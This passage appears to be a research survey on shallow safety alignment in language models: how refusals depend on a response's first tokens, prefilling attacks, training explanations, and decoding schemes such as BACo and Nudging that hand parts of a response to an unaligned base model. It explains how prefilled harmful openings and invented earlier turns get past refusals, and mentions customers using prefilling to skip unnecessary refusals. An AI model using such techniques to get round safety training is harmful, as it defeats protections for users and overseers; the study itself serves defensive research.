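These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2, though they look worse, because Qi and colleagues counted harmful responses while Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by keyword. A response with no refusal in its next 50 tokens might turn into a refusal later, decline in words that the search doesn't cover, or continue harmlessly. A refusal rate below 10% therefore doesn't mean that more than 90% of the responses were harmful, and we can't tell from the comparison whether newer models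 have become more or less dependent on the opening. The results do show that models from 2025 still depended on it. The supplied text again came from harmful answers, so the earlier reservation about base models' own openings still applies.

The same study helps explain why refusals disappear. In a chat model's input, a short run of formatting tokens marks the start of the assistant's turn. When Zhang and colleagues inserted these tokens again in the middle of a harmful response, Claude Sonnet 4 refused in more than 95% of cases, even after 500 harmful tokens. The harmful text was still in the model's context, and the only change was that the next token now came at the start of a turn.

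They also examined the models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token. A simple linear classifier that read the hidden states at the inserted markers could separate harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy. It did consistently worse when it read the state at the last ordinary token of the response. The aligned models' hidden states evidently still contained information that a response was harmful, but in the middle of a sentence it had little influence on the next token. Refusal therefore depends partly on format, because it needs a place in the conversation that resembles the places where the model refused during training.

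That result is some reason to be cautious about schemes in which the base model writes only the first few words of a response. The aligned model then takes over mid-turn, where Zhang and colleagues found refusals hard to trigger. They tested only continuations of harmful text, so their experiment can't show how much a few harmless words would matter.

Recent papers mostly measure how far a new training method can change the dependence of refusals on the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, compares ordinary DPO with Staged-Competence, a method that presents training examples in a planned order. It measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response, averaged over 200 such responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence. The model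 trained with Staged-Competence also resisted prefilling better.

Ordinary DPO also suppressed unsafe tokens well past the opening, but less strongly. The depth of safety alignment varies by degree and depends on the training method, so a result for one aligned model doesn't automatically transfer to another.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, and its own measurements concern a specially trained model. That model first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. Throughout the assessment, its predictions differed from those of an unaligned counterpart that uses the same format. The difference was largest around the decision, and the two models' predictions converged afterward.

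The paper presents this as a way to avoid dependence on a short refusal phrase. It does move the dependence away from the first few tokens, but the convergence after the decision suggests that safety in models of this kind is still concentrated in one later part of the response. A base model that wrote the opening of such a response would interrupt the assessment, and one that wrote the decision might do more damage.

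### Who can supply an opening

Prefilling also has ordinary uses, and Anthropic once encouraged it. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of its older documentation, recommends prefilling to skip introductory remarks, force a format such as JSON and keep a character consistent in role-play. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) pointed out in the preprint of their paper that this interface exposed Claude to the same kind of misuse as open models. In a later version of the documentation, Anthropic limited prefilling to requests without extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

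Anthropic then stopped supporting prefilled responses in new models. According to its *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 launched without this support on February 5, 2026. The notes list the same restriction for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. The new models return an error if a request contains the beginning of Claude's next response, but models from before the 4.6 generation, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept such requests.

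Anthropic has given two different but compatible reasons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests, it called prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". In *Prompting best practices*, its guide for developers, it explained that the models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. The guide also lists what people had used prefilling for, including getting past unnecessary refusals. Customers with legitimate aims had evidently found that the opening of a response could override a refusal.

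Withdrawing the feature doesn't show that the newer models would recover from a harmful opening. In its safety tests, Anthropic still let an automated auditor prefill partial responses from Opus 4.6, but it told the model scoring the transcripts not to count the resulting behaviour as an opportunity for real-world misuse. The reported scores cover a weaker technique that is still available, in which a user invents complete earlier turns where Claude appears to have cooperated with harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to this, though less so than other models and slightly less than Opus 4.5.

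An interface rule like this can't protect a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs the model controls every token of its response. But it does limit who can build a base-drafting system. In such a system, the aligned model continues a response that the base model started, which is technically the same as prefilling. Outside developers can't do this directly through an interface that rejects partial responses, but people who run open models can, and so can a provider that combines its own models behind the interface.

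## Why training puts refusals at the start

Ordinary safety training doesn't specify how far into a response a model should still be able to refuse. Qi and colleagues think this gap explains shallow safety alignment, and they see it in both main stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't naturally write example answers that begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores responses written by the model being trained. Once that model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful text that would lower its reward.

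### Examples that refuse at once

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls the pattern in the training examples a "refusal position bias", because words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" consistently appear within the first few tokens. Trained models show the same pattern. In 478 of 800 responses to prompts designed to get around safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used refusal words within the first five tokens. Only two of the other 322 responses contained a later refusal. For the 70B version, two of the 359 responses without an early refusal contained a later one. These counts only describe what the models write, so they can't show that the training examples caused the pattern.

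Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, came closer to testing the cause. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and varied where the refusal came. The model trained with refusals at the start of the response, as usual, failed to refuse in 75.3% of cases after being given 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The model trained with refusals after 50 tokens of a harmful answer failed in 3.8%. A failure meant that the next 50 tokens contained no standard refusal phrase, which is not quite the same as a harmful response. Both models had trained on the same refusals, so the difference must come from what preceded them. The second model's failure rate rose to 20.9% when it was given 100 tokens, twice the length used in training.

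Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on pairs of better and worse responses with the ends cut off. A reward model trained on complete responses picked the better answer 75.9% of the time on a standard test. Training on only the first 40% of each response gave 76.4%, and on the first quarter, 69.9%. A reward model can evidently learn most of what it needs without seeing how a response ends. But 40% of a long response may be hundreds of tokens, and the data covered general quality as well as safety, so this can't explain a concentration in the first five tokens.

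### What reinforcement learning samples

Suppose that during reinforcement learning, a model refuses a harmful request at the first token with a probability of 0.99. About one in 100 sampled responses will begin some other way, and the model can learn what to do after a non-refusing opening only from that one. If the model returns to a refusal after 10% of such openings, training can reward this recovery only about once in 1,000 samples.

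Some training methods sample a group of responses to each request and learn from the differences in their rewards. If the model refuses 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 would contain only refusals ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$). If the refusals in a group all earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from that group. DAPO, one such method, discards requests whose samples are all good or all bad. As a result, the model learns less about the rest of the response as it gets better at opening with a refusal.

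In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy that follows from this argument. They trained one model with ordinary DAPO and another with DAPO on the same prompts, but with some responses starting from flawed reasoning written by another model. When they later supplied harmful reasoning, the model trained on flawed starts scored about 24% higher on safety than the models it was compared with, including the one trained with ordinary DAPO. We would expect this result if ordinary training rarely reaches such text.

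The example treats each opening as a separate case, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trained models on hard problems by starting them partway through correct solutions, and found that this also changed their predictions after openings that never appeared in training. A model could therefore learn something about recovery without practising it, though this learning is weak and indirect because samples are scarce.

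### Weaker gradients at later positions

Three papers have tried to derive the pattern from the mathematics of training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper from the AAAI-26 conference, attribute it to position. They start from the usual training loss, a sum of one term per token, and define the size of the gradient at position $t$ as

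$$\mathrm{GradMag}(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\rVert_2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. They argue that this size falls along the response for two reasons. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient as it passes through the model. Early tokens also affect every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive contributions from many terms of the loss. As a result, training changes the early positions thoroughly and leaves the later ones incomplete.

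This argument is not a proof, and the paper reports no measured values of GradMag. Its evidence comes from comparing models after training. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model considers more probable than the aligned model does. They found about 45 at the first positions of harmful responses and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless ones.

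They treat these tokens as signs of unfinished learning, but such tokens must appear whenever two distributions differ. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the aligned model raises one token's probability, it has to lower another's. The number of these tokens was also highest at the start, where their account says training was most complete. A transformer (the architecture of these models) also has no separate weights for early positions, which is a problem for the claim about early tokens.

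### Continuing whatever has begun

Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the base model's confidence. Their starting point is what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to continue a response in the way it began. Formally, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of each next token in the training response:

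$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers. Training then has little to correct late in a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 minus the token's current probability. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 at the start of a refusal, the push is 0.8. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is 0.01.

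The same confidence makes harmful continuations hard to change through training. When one token has nearly all of the probability, a small change in the weights barely changes the distribution. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient at late positions is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In their main theorem, they extend this result to many training steps and conclude that the model's late predictions stay close to the base model's.

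The theorem requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of steps grows, so it doesn't show that longer or more forceful training would stay shallow. It also requires a base model that is nearly certain of the next token. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They accept that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption. At 0.5 the bound no longer restricts anything, although the average may combine many positions where the probability was near 1 with a few where several tokens were plausible.

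### Where harm is decided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses reinforcement learning that minimises expected harm, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect from the finished response once the first $t$ tokens are known. The gradient of expected harm is then a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

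A position contributes only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the harm horizon, and proves that later positions contribute exactly zero. Changing the model's behaviour at those positions would still incur the penalty, so leaving it unchanged is optimal under the training objective. More data or better optimisation would not help unless the objective also changed.

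Young measures each position's influence by the variance in expected harm that its token resolves. In the earlier example, the model starts without a refusal in 1% of responses and recovers in 10% of those. If recovery can happen only at the second token, and every response that neither refuses nor recovers ends in harm, the first token resolves a variance of 0.0080, about 90% of the total, and the second resolves 0.0009. The second token's figure is low because only 1% of responses start without a refusal. In those responses, it resolves a variance of 0.09. If the model never recovered, the second token's share would be zero.

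Real models don't have such a sharp horizon. In the prefilling tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat often avoided a harmful response even when given the first forty tokens of one, so the opening did not determine whether the rest would be harmful. Young's paper, which contains no experiments, also assumes a fixed and known measure of harm, whereas developers use reward models that make mistakes.

### Telling the explanations apart

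These explanations partly describe different kinds of training. Lyu and colleagues cover supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while Young covers reinforcement learning, so both could be right about a model that went through all three. The scarcity of harmful samples matters less for DPO, which is given harmful responses to train on. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that ordinary DPO suppressed unsafe tokens well past the opening, which fits poorly with the conclusion that late predictions hardly change.

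The *ShallowDefend* model makes its safety decision only after an assessment, and it changed most around that decision. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. If position alone weakened the gradient, a model should have trouble learning such a late decision, so these results favour explanations based on confidence or harm over one based on position. However, they come from a single, specially trained model.

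The base model's confidence and the response's harmfulness are harder to separate because both are usually settled early. A useful test would look at tokens where only one of them is settled. Partway through a harmful answer, a base model may be unsure which of two synonyms to use, though the answer is equally harmful with either. Lyu and colleagues' account predicts a substantial gradient there, and Young's predicts almost none. Elsewhere, the base model may be almost certain to continue, while an unlikely "However" would begin a refusal. Under Young's account, the gradient there could be useful if training samples that word often enough, whereas Lyu and colleagues' account predicts very little gradient. Researchers could record gradients at such tokens during safety training. Qi and colleagues measured gradients during harmful fine-tuning, which removes refusals instead of teaching them.

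Young proposes another test, comparing how likely the aligned and base models are to return to a refusal when continuing the same harmful text. Because all positions share weights, training could change predictions late in a response as a side effect, without making a return to refusal more likely. In that case, a KL divergence of 0.5 at those positions would not be evidence of deep safety alignment.

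One result from Bach and colleagues suggests that some tendency to recover survives. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favored, which exaggerates the difference between the aligned model and the base model. When responses began with four supplied tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the aligned model were no more inclined to refuse than the base model at that point, exaggerating the difference should not have made its responses so much safer. But four tokens is very early in a response, and a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model refused.

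### Openings written by another model

Safety training uses example responses and text that the aligned model samples itself. An opening written by a base model usually isn't in either set. For example, if the aligned model gives each of five base-written tokens a probability of 0.1, it would produce that opening about once in 100,000 samples. So it has probably had very little training on how to continue from such an opening. This is an inference, since none of these studies had an aligned model continue an opening written by a base model after a harmful request.

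On Lyu and colleagues' account, the aligned model will tend to continue whatever the base model began. On Young's account, much depends on whether the opening has already determined the outcome. If the base model has only repeated the question, it hasn't, so the aligned model's training to refuse could still take effect.

The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who had reasoning models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request. Those words came from either the least safe or the safest of five models trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

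| Model that continues | Own reasoning throughout | Started by the least safe model (1.5B) | Started by the safest model (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The 32B model scored about the same when it continued from its own earlier reasoning, so supplying text doesn't by itself make the model less safe. Text from a different model moved the score towards that model's level of safety, whether that was higher or lower. An unfamiliar beginning therefore doesn't automatically remove refusals, and one from a safer model can make them more likely.

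These openings came from models responding to the request in their usual way, which makes them more like base drafting than the openings in most prefilling tests. But even the least safe of these models had learned to reason in an assistant's format, which a base model has not, and the openings were long, at 200 words.

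## How decoding schemes divide a response between two models

A decoding scheme that combines a base model with an aligned model needs a rule for which model writes each token. That rule determines whether the aligned model ever has to continue an opening the base model wrote. BACo and Nudging, two schemes with published algorithms, both choose the model based on the base model's confidence, but in opposite ways. To see the difference on a harmless request, suppose again that a user asks for a summer destination in the United States.

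### How BACo writes a response

In BACo, short for Base-Aligned Model Collaboration, the aligned model always samples the first token, say "You". After that, a router picks the writer. It makes a new choice only when the last token completed a word, so if "Savannah" takes two tokens, the same model writes both. The chosen model samples from its own distribution, given the request and all the text so far, whichever model wrote it. If $c_t$ is the request plus the text before position $t$, and $m_t$ is the router's current choice, then

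$$y_t \sim P_{m_t}(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad m_t \in \{\text{base}, \text{aligned}\}$$

The aligned model receives the request in its usual chat format, and the base model receives it in a plain layout. BACo is a form of unchecked base drafting because the aligned model can't reject a word the base model has written.

Either model can sample the token that ends a response, but BACo accepts it only if it is also the aligned model's most probable next token. Otherwise, the same model samples again with the end token excluded. Wang and colleagues added this rule because each model has to continue text it would have been unlikely to write, which may cause aligned models to stop too soon and base models to repeat themselves or produce long lists.

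The rule doesn't prevent every early ending. BACo once responded to a request for a joke with "Here's one for ya." and stopped. Such endings were more common at thresholds where the base model wrote more of the text.

### BACo's routing rules

The simplest router, BACo-P, uses the highest probability that the base model gives to any next token:

$$m_t = \begin{cases} \text{base} & \text{if } \max_y P_{\text{base}}(y \mid c_t) < \gamma \\ \text{aligned} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

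The routing threshold γ ranges from 0, where the aligned model writes everything, to 1, where the base model writes almost everything after the first token. A low top probability suggests that several continuations are plausible, so that position is a natural place to add variety.

BACo-H instead picks the base model when the entropy of its next-token distribution is above the threshold, $H_{\text{base}}(c_t) > \gamma$. A higher threshold gives the base model fewer words, the reverse of BACo-P. The two measures can disagree. If the base model splits its probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 between three tokens, the entropy is about 1.1. If it gives one token 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly over 600 others, the entropy is about 4.5. BACo-P treats these positions alike, while BACo-H with a threshold of 2 would give only the second to the base model.

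Two other rules depend on the kind of token. BACo-Punc picks the aligned model when that model's top token is punctuation or formatting, such as a line break. BACo-FC picks the aligned model when that token is a function word, such as "and" or "if". The reasoning is that readers notice variety mainly in content words, while base and aligned models often disagree about style and formatting.

Routers can also apply several rules in order. The best one in the experiments, BACo-P-Punc, checks for punctuation before it looks at the probability. If $A$ is the set of punctuation and formatting tokens,

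$$m_t = \begin{cases} \text{aligned} & \text{if } \arg\max_y P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid c_t) \in A \\ \text{base} & \text{otherwise, if } \max_y P_{\text{base}}(y \mid c_t) < \gamma \\ \text{aligned} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula follows the main text and pseudocode of Wang and colleagues' paper. An appendix instead gives a combined rule in which the base model writes if its next token isn't punctuation or if its top probability is below γ. Taken literally, this rule would give the base model most of the text at any threshold, so γ would hardly matter. Anyone rebuilding the system would first need to resolve this discrepancy.

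To show the effect of γ under BACo-P, Wang and colleagues asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, using greedy decoding. All six published versions open with "Here is a story about a girl and her dog". At γ = 1, Mary and her dog Spot play with a ball in the park, and the text is 46 tokens long. At γ = 0.3, the girl is Lily, the dog is a golden retriever called Max, and the text is 85 tokens long. At γ = 0.1, the story begins with a sunset over a town called Dogwood, and the text is 150 tokens long, compared with 146 for the aligned model alone.

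### Nudging and the opposite rule

Fei and colleagues designed Nudging to make a large base model behave like an aligned one without training it. The base model writes by default, and a small aligned model supplies a word when the base model is uncertain:

$$m_t = \begin{cases} \text{aligned} & \text{if } \max_y P_{\text{base}}(y \mid c_t) < \gamma \\ \text{base} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

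Nudging is BACo-P with the two models swapped. At an uncertain position, Nudging calls the aligned model, while BACo-P calls the base model. The table shows each scheme's choices for an invented response with γ = 0.5, assuming both have reached the same text.

| Text so far | Base model's top probability | BACo-P | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.15 | Aligned, by fixed rule | Aligned |
| You | 0.45 | Base | Aligned |
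| You could | 0.70 | Aligned | Base |
| You could visit | 0.40 | Base | Aligned |

Both choices are reasonable because uncertain positions include many of the tokens that alignment changes, as well as places where the text could continue in many ways. Nudging uses these positions to make the response sound more like an assistant's, while BACo uses them to add variety.

Wang and colleagues credit Nudging with the rule that the aligned model writes the first token, but Nudging's published algorithm has no such rule. If the base model is confident about how to begin, it writes the opening. In the published examples, the base model was often uncertain at that point, so the aligned model supplied opening words such as "Sure," or "Great,".

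The aligned model inserts a whole word each time, with any attached punctuation. When the aligned model inserted only one token, the Llama-2 base model tended to turn "Sure" into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

Nudging has the aligned model draft up to 16 tokens whenever the base model is uncertain, and uses the draft to decide when to stop. If the draft reaches the end of the response, Nudging adds all of it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps only the first word. The aligned model therefore controls when the response ends, apart from a length limit and a check for repetition.

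Fei and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The aligned model supplied about 10% of the tokens in most tests, and its share on open-ended instructions ranged from 5.5% with Gemma-2 to 17.9% with OLMo. Across 11 benchmarks, the Llama-2-70B base model averaged 33.8% alone and 57.9% when the 7B chat model supplied some of the tokens. The 7B chat model averaged 42.5% alone, and the aligned 70B model averaged 56.7%.

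The method worked less well with Llama 3. On many benchmarks, Llama-3-70B with words inserted from Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse than the small aligned model alone. Fei and colleagues think this is because Llama 3's later training also strengthened skills such as mathematics and coding, which a few inserted words can't pass on to the base model.

### Averaging the two distributions

Instead of choosing one model at each step, a scheme can combine their probabilities and sample from the result. Suppose that after "You could visit", the models give these probabilities:

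| Next token | Aligned model | Base model | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowstone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| Maine | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.195 |
| Savannah | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.205 |

With γ = 0.5 and ordinary sampling, the chance of "Savannah" is 40% under BACo-P, 1% under Nudging and about 20% under plain averaging.

Plain averaging has done poorly in tests. Fei and colleagues tested a version limited to each model's five most probable tokens, and it scored 5 to 10 percentage points below Nudging in all three model families. One likely reason is that averaging gives the base model some influence at every position, even where the aligned model is certain. If the base model has a 2% chance of going off topic at each token and the aligned model has none, the average has a 1% chance. Over 200 tokens, the response would go off topic at least once about 87% of the time.

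Conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Mind the Gap*, limits this problem by letting the aligned model decide which tokens are allowed. It then takes a weighted average of log-probabilities:

$$\text{score}(y) = \gamma \ln P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid c_t) + (1-\gamma)\ln P_{\text{base}}(y \mid c_t), \qquad y \in V_t$$

$V_t$ is the set of tokens that nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps from the aligned model's distribution. All other tokens get probability zero. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities.

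In the example, $V_t$ contains only "Yellowstone" and "Maine", so "Savannah", the base model's most likely token, is excluded. With γ = 0.5, "Yellowstone" gets a probability of 0.76 and "Maine" 0.24. If the aligned model gives one token a probability above 0.95, the base model has no influence at that position.

In the formula, a higher γ gives more weight to the aligned model, but the paper says that raising γ would increase diversity. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results, since every experiment used γ = 0.5.

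Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on story writing with five pairs of models. Stories written from the same prompt became more diverse for every pair except Llama 3.1 8B, without losing quality. They call the gains significant but modest. Combining the distributions before cutting off unlikely tokens increased variety further but often produced poor text. Every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human-written story to keep the base model on task, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would begin a response by itself.

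### Longer turns and other ways to use a base model

BACo and Nudging can switch models at every word. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Switch Generation, in which a small language model trained for the purpose chooses a model for each 50-token segment. The options are a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a fully aligned version.

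To train this switcher, Feng and colleagues built partial answers by switching between models at random. They had each of the three models add one segment to a partial answer, then completed each version 32 times by random switching. The switcher learned to pick the model whose segment led to the best average score. In principle it could pick the base model to open a response, but by default the aligned model writes the first and last 50 tokens, which leaves ample room for a refusal phrase.

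Switch Generation scored best on 13 of 18 datasets. On a test of variety in movie reviews, the version with a switcher trained for each task scored 17.4, compared with 13.8 for the base model and 0.9 for the aligned model. Feng and colleagues also tried switching at random on five tasks. It did worse than the trained switcher on four of them, including school mathematics (44.7% compared with 59.6%), and slightly better on the fifth, which tests pluralism. Methods that combine the models' probabilities had the lowest average of the four types of baseline, in line with the poor results for plain averaging.

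Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the method in *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), fixes the division of the response in advance. A small aligned model $m$ writes the first $k$ tokens of a response to the request $x$, and a large base model $M$ continues from there:

$$y = \big[\,y^m_{1:k}\,;\; M(x,\, y^m_{1:k})\,\big]$$

The method relies on the finding that a base model can often produce a well-aligned response if given a well-aligned beginning. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect when they supplied base models with refusal phrases.

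There is also some evidence against letting a base model choose the first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* compares the base and aligned versions of Gemma 4 31B. The base model spread its probability over more first tokens, but its less likely choices led to fewer correct answers, whereas the aligned model's unlikely first tokens reduced accuracy only slightly. A scheme could therefore add variety without a base model by having the aligned model start with one of its own unlikely tokens.

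In other uses, a base model writes whole texts. *BARE* (2025) uses base models to generate synthetic data. Across 500 generated newsgroup posts, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B covered 19 of 20 topics and the aligned version covered 14. On one other task, the base model's output was less varied because it repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combines the two models' weights instead of their text. It replaces a continuous block of the aligned model's layers with the corresponding layers from the base model, choosing the block that gives the most diversity while keeping quality above a set minimum. The resulting model writes every token, so there is no handover during the response.

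The table compares the schemes that use both models while generating a response.

| Scheme | First token | Tokens where the base model is uncertain | End of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACo-P | Aligned model | Base model, after the first token | Either model, if ending is the aligned model's top choice |
| Nudging | Aligned model if the base model is uncertain, otherwise base model | Aligned model | Aligned model |
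| Conformative decoding | Both, among the aligned model's likely tokens | Both, among the aligned model's likely tokens | Both, if ending is among the aligned model's likely tokens |
| Switch Generation | Aligned model by default | The model chosen for that segment | Aligned model by default |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Small aligned model | Small aligned model for the first $k$ tokens, then base model | Base model |

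None of these schemes requires the base model to write the opening. BACo comes closest, because its base model can take over at the second word and is most likely to do so where many continuations are possible.

### What BACo gained in diversity and quality

Changing γ moves BACo along a curve from high quality to high diversity, so Wang and colleagues compared whole curves. Coverage is the area under a method's curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominance is the share of the best available trade-offs that the method produces. They averaged both scores over three datasets and many pairs of diversity and quality measures.

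BACo's coverage was 0.403, compared with 0.261 for Nudging, 0.186 for the aligned model at various temperatures, and 0.098 for the base model. However, the aligned model led overall on dominance, with 39.0% to BACo's 32.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to high temperatures, which produce long, poor responses with many different words. When they measured differences in meaning, BACo led by 40.5% to 29.2%.

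In one BACo example, the request was to name a reputed job. The aligned model answered "Data Scientist" seven times out of ten and "Pilot" the other three. The base model rambled, and one of its answers consisted of remarks about being an assistant. BACo's answers included a doctor, a policeman, a nurse anesthetist and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant.

The variety seems to come from the base model. When Wang and colleagues paired two aligned models under the same router, coverage on NoveltyBench was 0.014, compared with 0.474 when they paired a base model with an aligned one.

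The importance of the routing rule is less clear. A router that picked the base model at random, with probability γ, had a coverage of 0.451, higher than BACo-P's 0.415. Wang and colleagues point out that random switching mostly varied the wording. On semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, the random router produced none of the best trade-offs. Across all measures of meaning, its dominance was 17.0%, compared with 31.3% for BACo-P-Punc.

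But even on measures of meaning, random switching had slightly higher coverage than BACo-P (0.409 versus 0.397). Much of the gain therefore seems to come from including the base model at all, and the probability rule was clearly better than random switching only when combined with the punctuation rule. BACo's advantage over Nudging also depended on the models. With Olmo 2, BACo had lower coverage than Nudging (0.236 versus 0.281), although it had the highest dominance.

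Human ratings strongly favoured BACo over the aligned model. Four computer science students compared the two on 20 prompts from each of two datasets, with three responses per method.

| | NoveltyBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of aligned model (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality of BACo (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| BACo judged more diverse | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| Most creative response came from BACo | 79.6% | 61.8% |

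The quality ratings show that BACo is a better way to gain variety than a very high temperature, but not that people prefer its writing to the aligned model's normal output. Before collecting the ratings, Wang and colleagues adjusted both systems until their reward-model scores nearly matched, at 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo. The aligned model had scored 7.62 on WildChat with default settings, so this adjustment apparently made it worse. In a published example, it ran at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three responses ended in gibberish. The raters also agreed much less about diversity than about quality.

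Min-p sampling, a milder method that drops tokens much less probable than the top one, is a more informative comparison. On Llama-3.1-70B, with BACo's threshold set to match min-p's average quality, 15% of BACo's outputs fell in the low-similarity range, compared with 8% of min-p's. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than the human ratings might suggest. In a test with the 8B models, BACo took 22.9 seconds per response, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model alone, and used nearly twice as much memory.

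### Where the base model writes

Under BACo-P-Punc, the base model's share of the tokens peaked early on all three datasets, as did the number of switches between the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that predictions become more confident as the context grows, so fewer positions fall below the threshold. The early peak suits a story, which can introduce any character at the beginning but has to stay coherent later. It suits lists less well, since every item should have the same chance to vary, so Wang and colleagues propose thresholds that change with position.

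Nudging adds more of the aligned model's words in response to the same early uncertainty, so the two schemes can produce very different openings from the same pair of models. Suppose BACo's base model has a 0.5 probability of writing each of the second to fifth words, independently of the others. The aligned model would then write all of the first five words in only about 6% of responses.

Even when the base model writes a word, it may choose the same word the aligned model would have. BACo's first eight answers about reputed jobs all began with "One reputed job is", as the aligned model's did, and differed only after that. The aligned model's first token may have been enough to make the base model write the rest of the phrase.

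## What base models do with harmful requests

The risk of letting a base model write the opening of a response depends on what the base model would write. Base models have had no safety training, but they still don't comply with every harmful request. The Llama-2 and Gemma base models that Qi and colleagues tested gave no harmful response to about 31% and 15% of the requests, respectively, and other base models have refused far more often.

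### How often base models refuse

In a 2024 test on 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The test counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so it probably missed refusals that were worded differently.

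A base model can refuse a harmful request without safety training, because it continues whatever document it is given. If the prompt looks like a conversation between a user and an assistant, a refusal is a plausible next line after a harmful request.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates. On harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, Llama-3-8B refused 48.0% and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35.2%. The paper also lists a Mistral model at 15.6% and describes all three as only pretrained. However, its description of the setup names the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which the researchers chose because the base version did not follow the prompt format reliably. Only the Llama and Qwen rates are therefore for base models. The instruction-tuned model refused least, so training a model to follow instructions doesn't necessarily make it refuse more.

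The results vary widely with the requests. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Qwen refused 61.0% and Llama 55.4%, which reverses their order. The harmful-response rates, as judged by a safety classifier, differ even more:

| Harmful requests from | Llama-3-8B base | Qwen-2.5-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.9% | 7.5% |
| HarmBench | 48.4% | 32.7% |
| XSTest | 64.5% | 61.5% |

The Qwen base model would look fairly safe if it were tested only on AdvBench. Both models did worse on XSTest, perhaps because its harmful requests are worded much like harmless ones.

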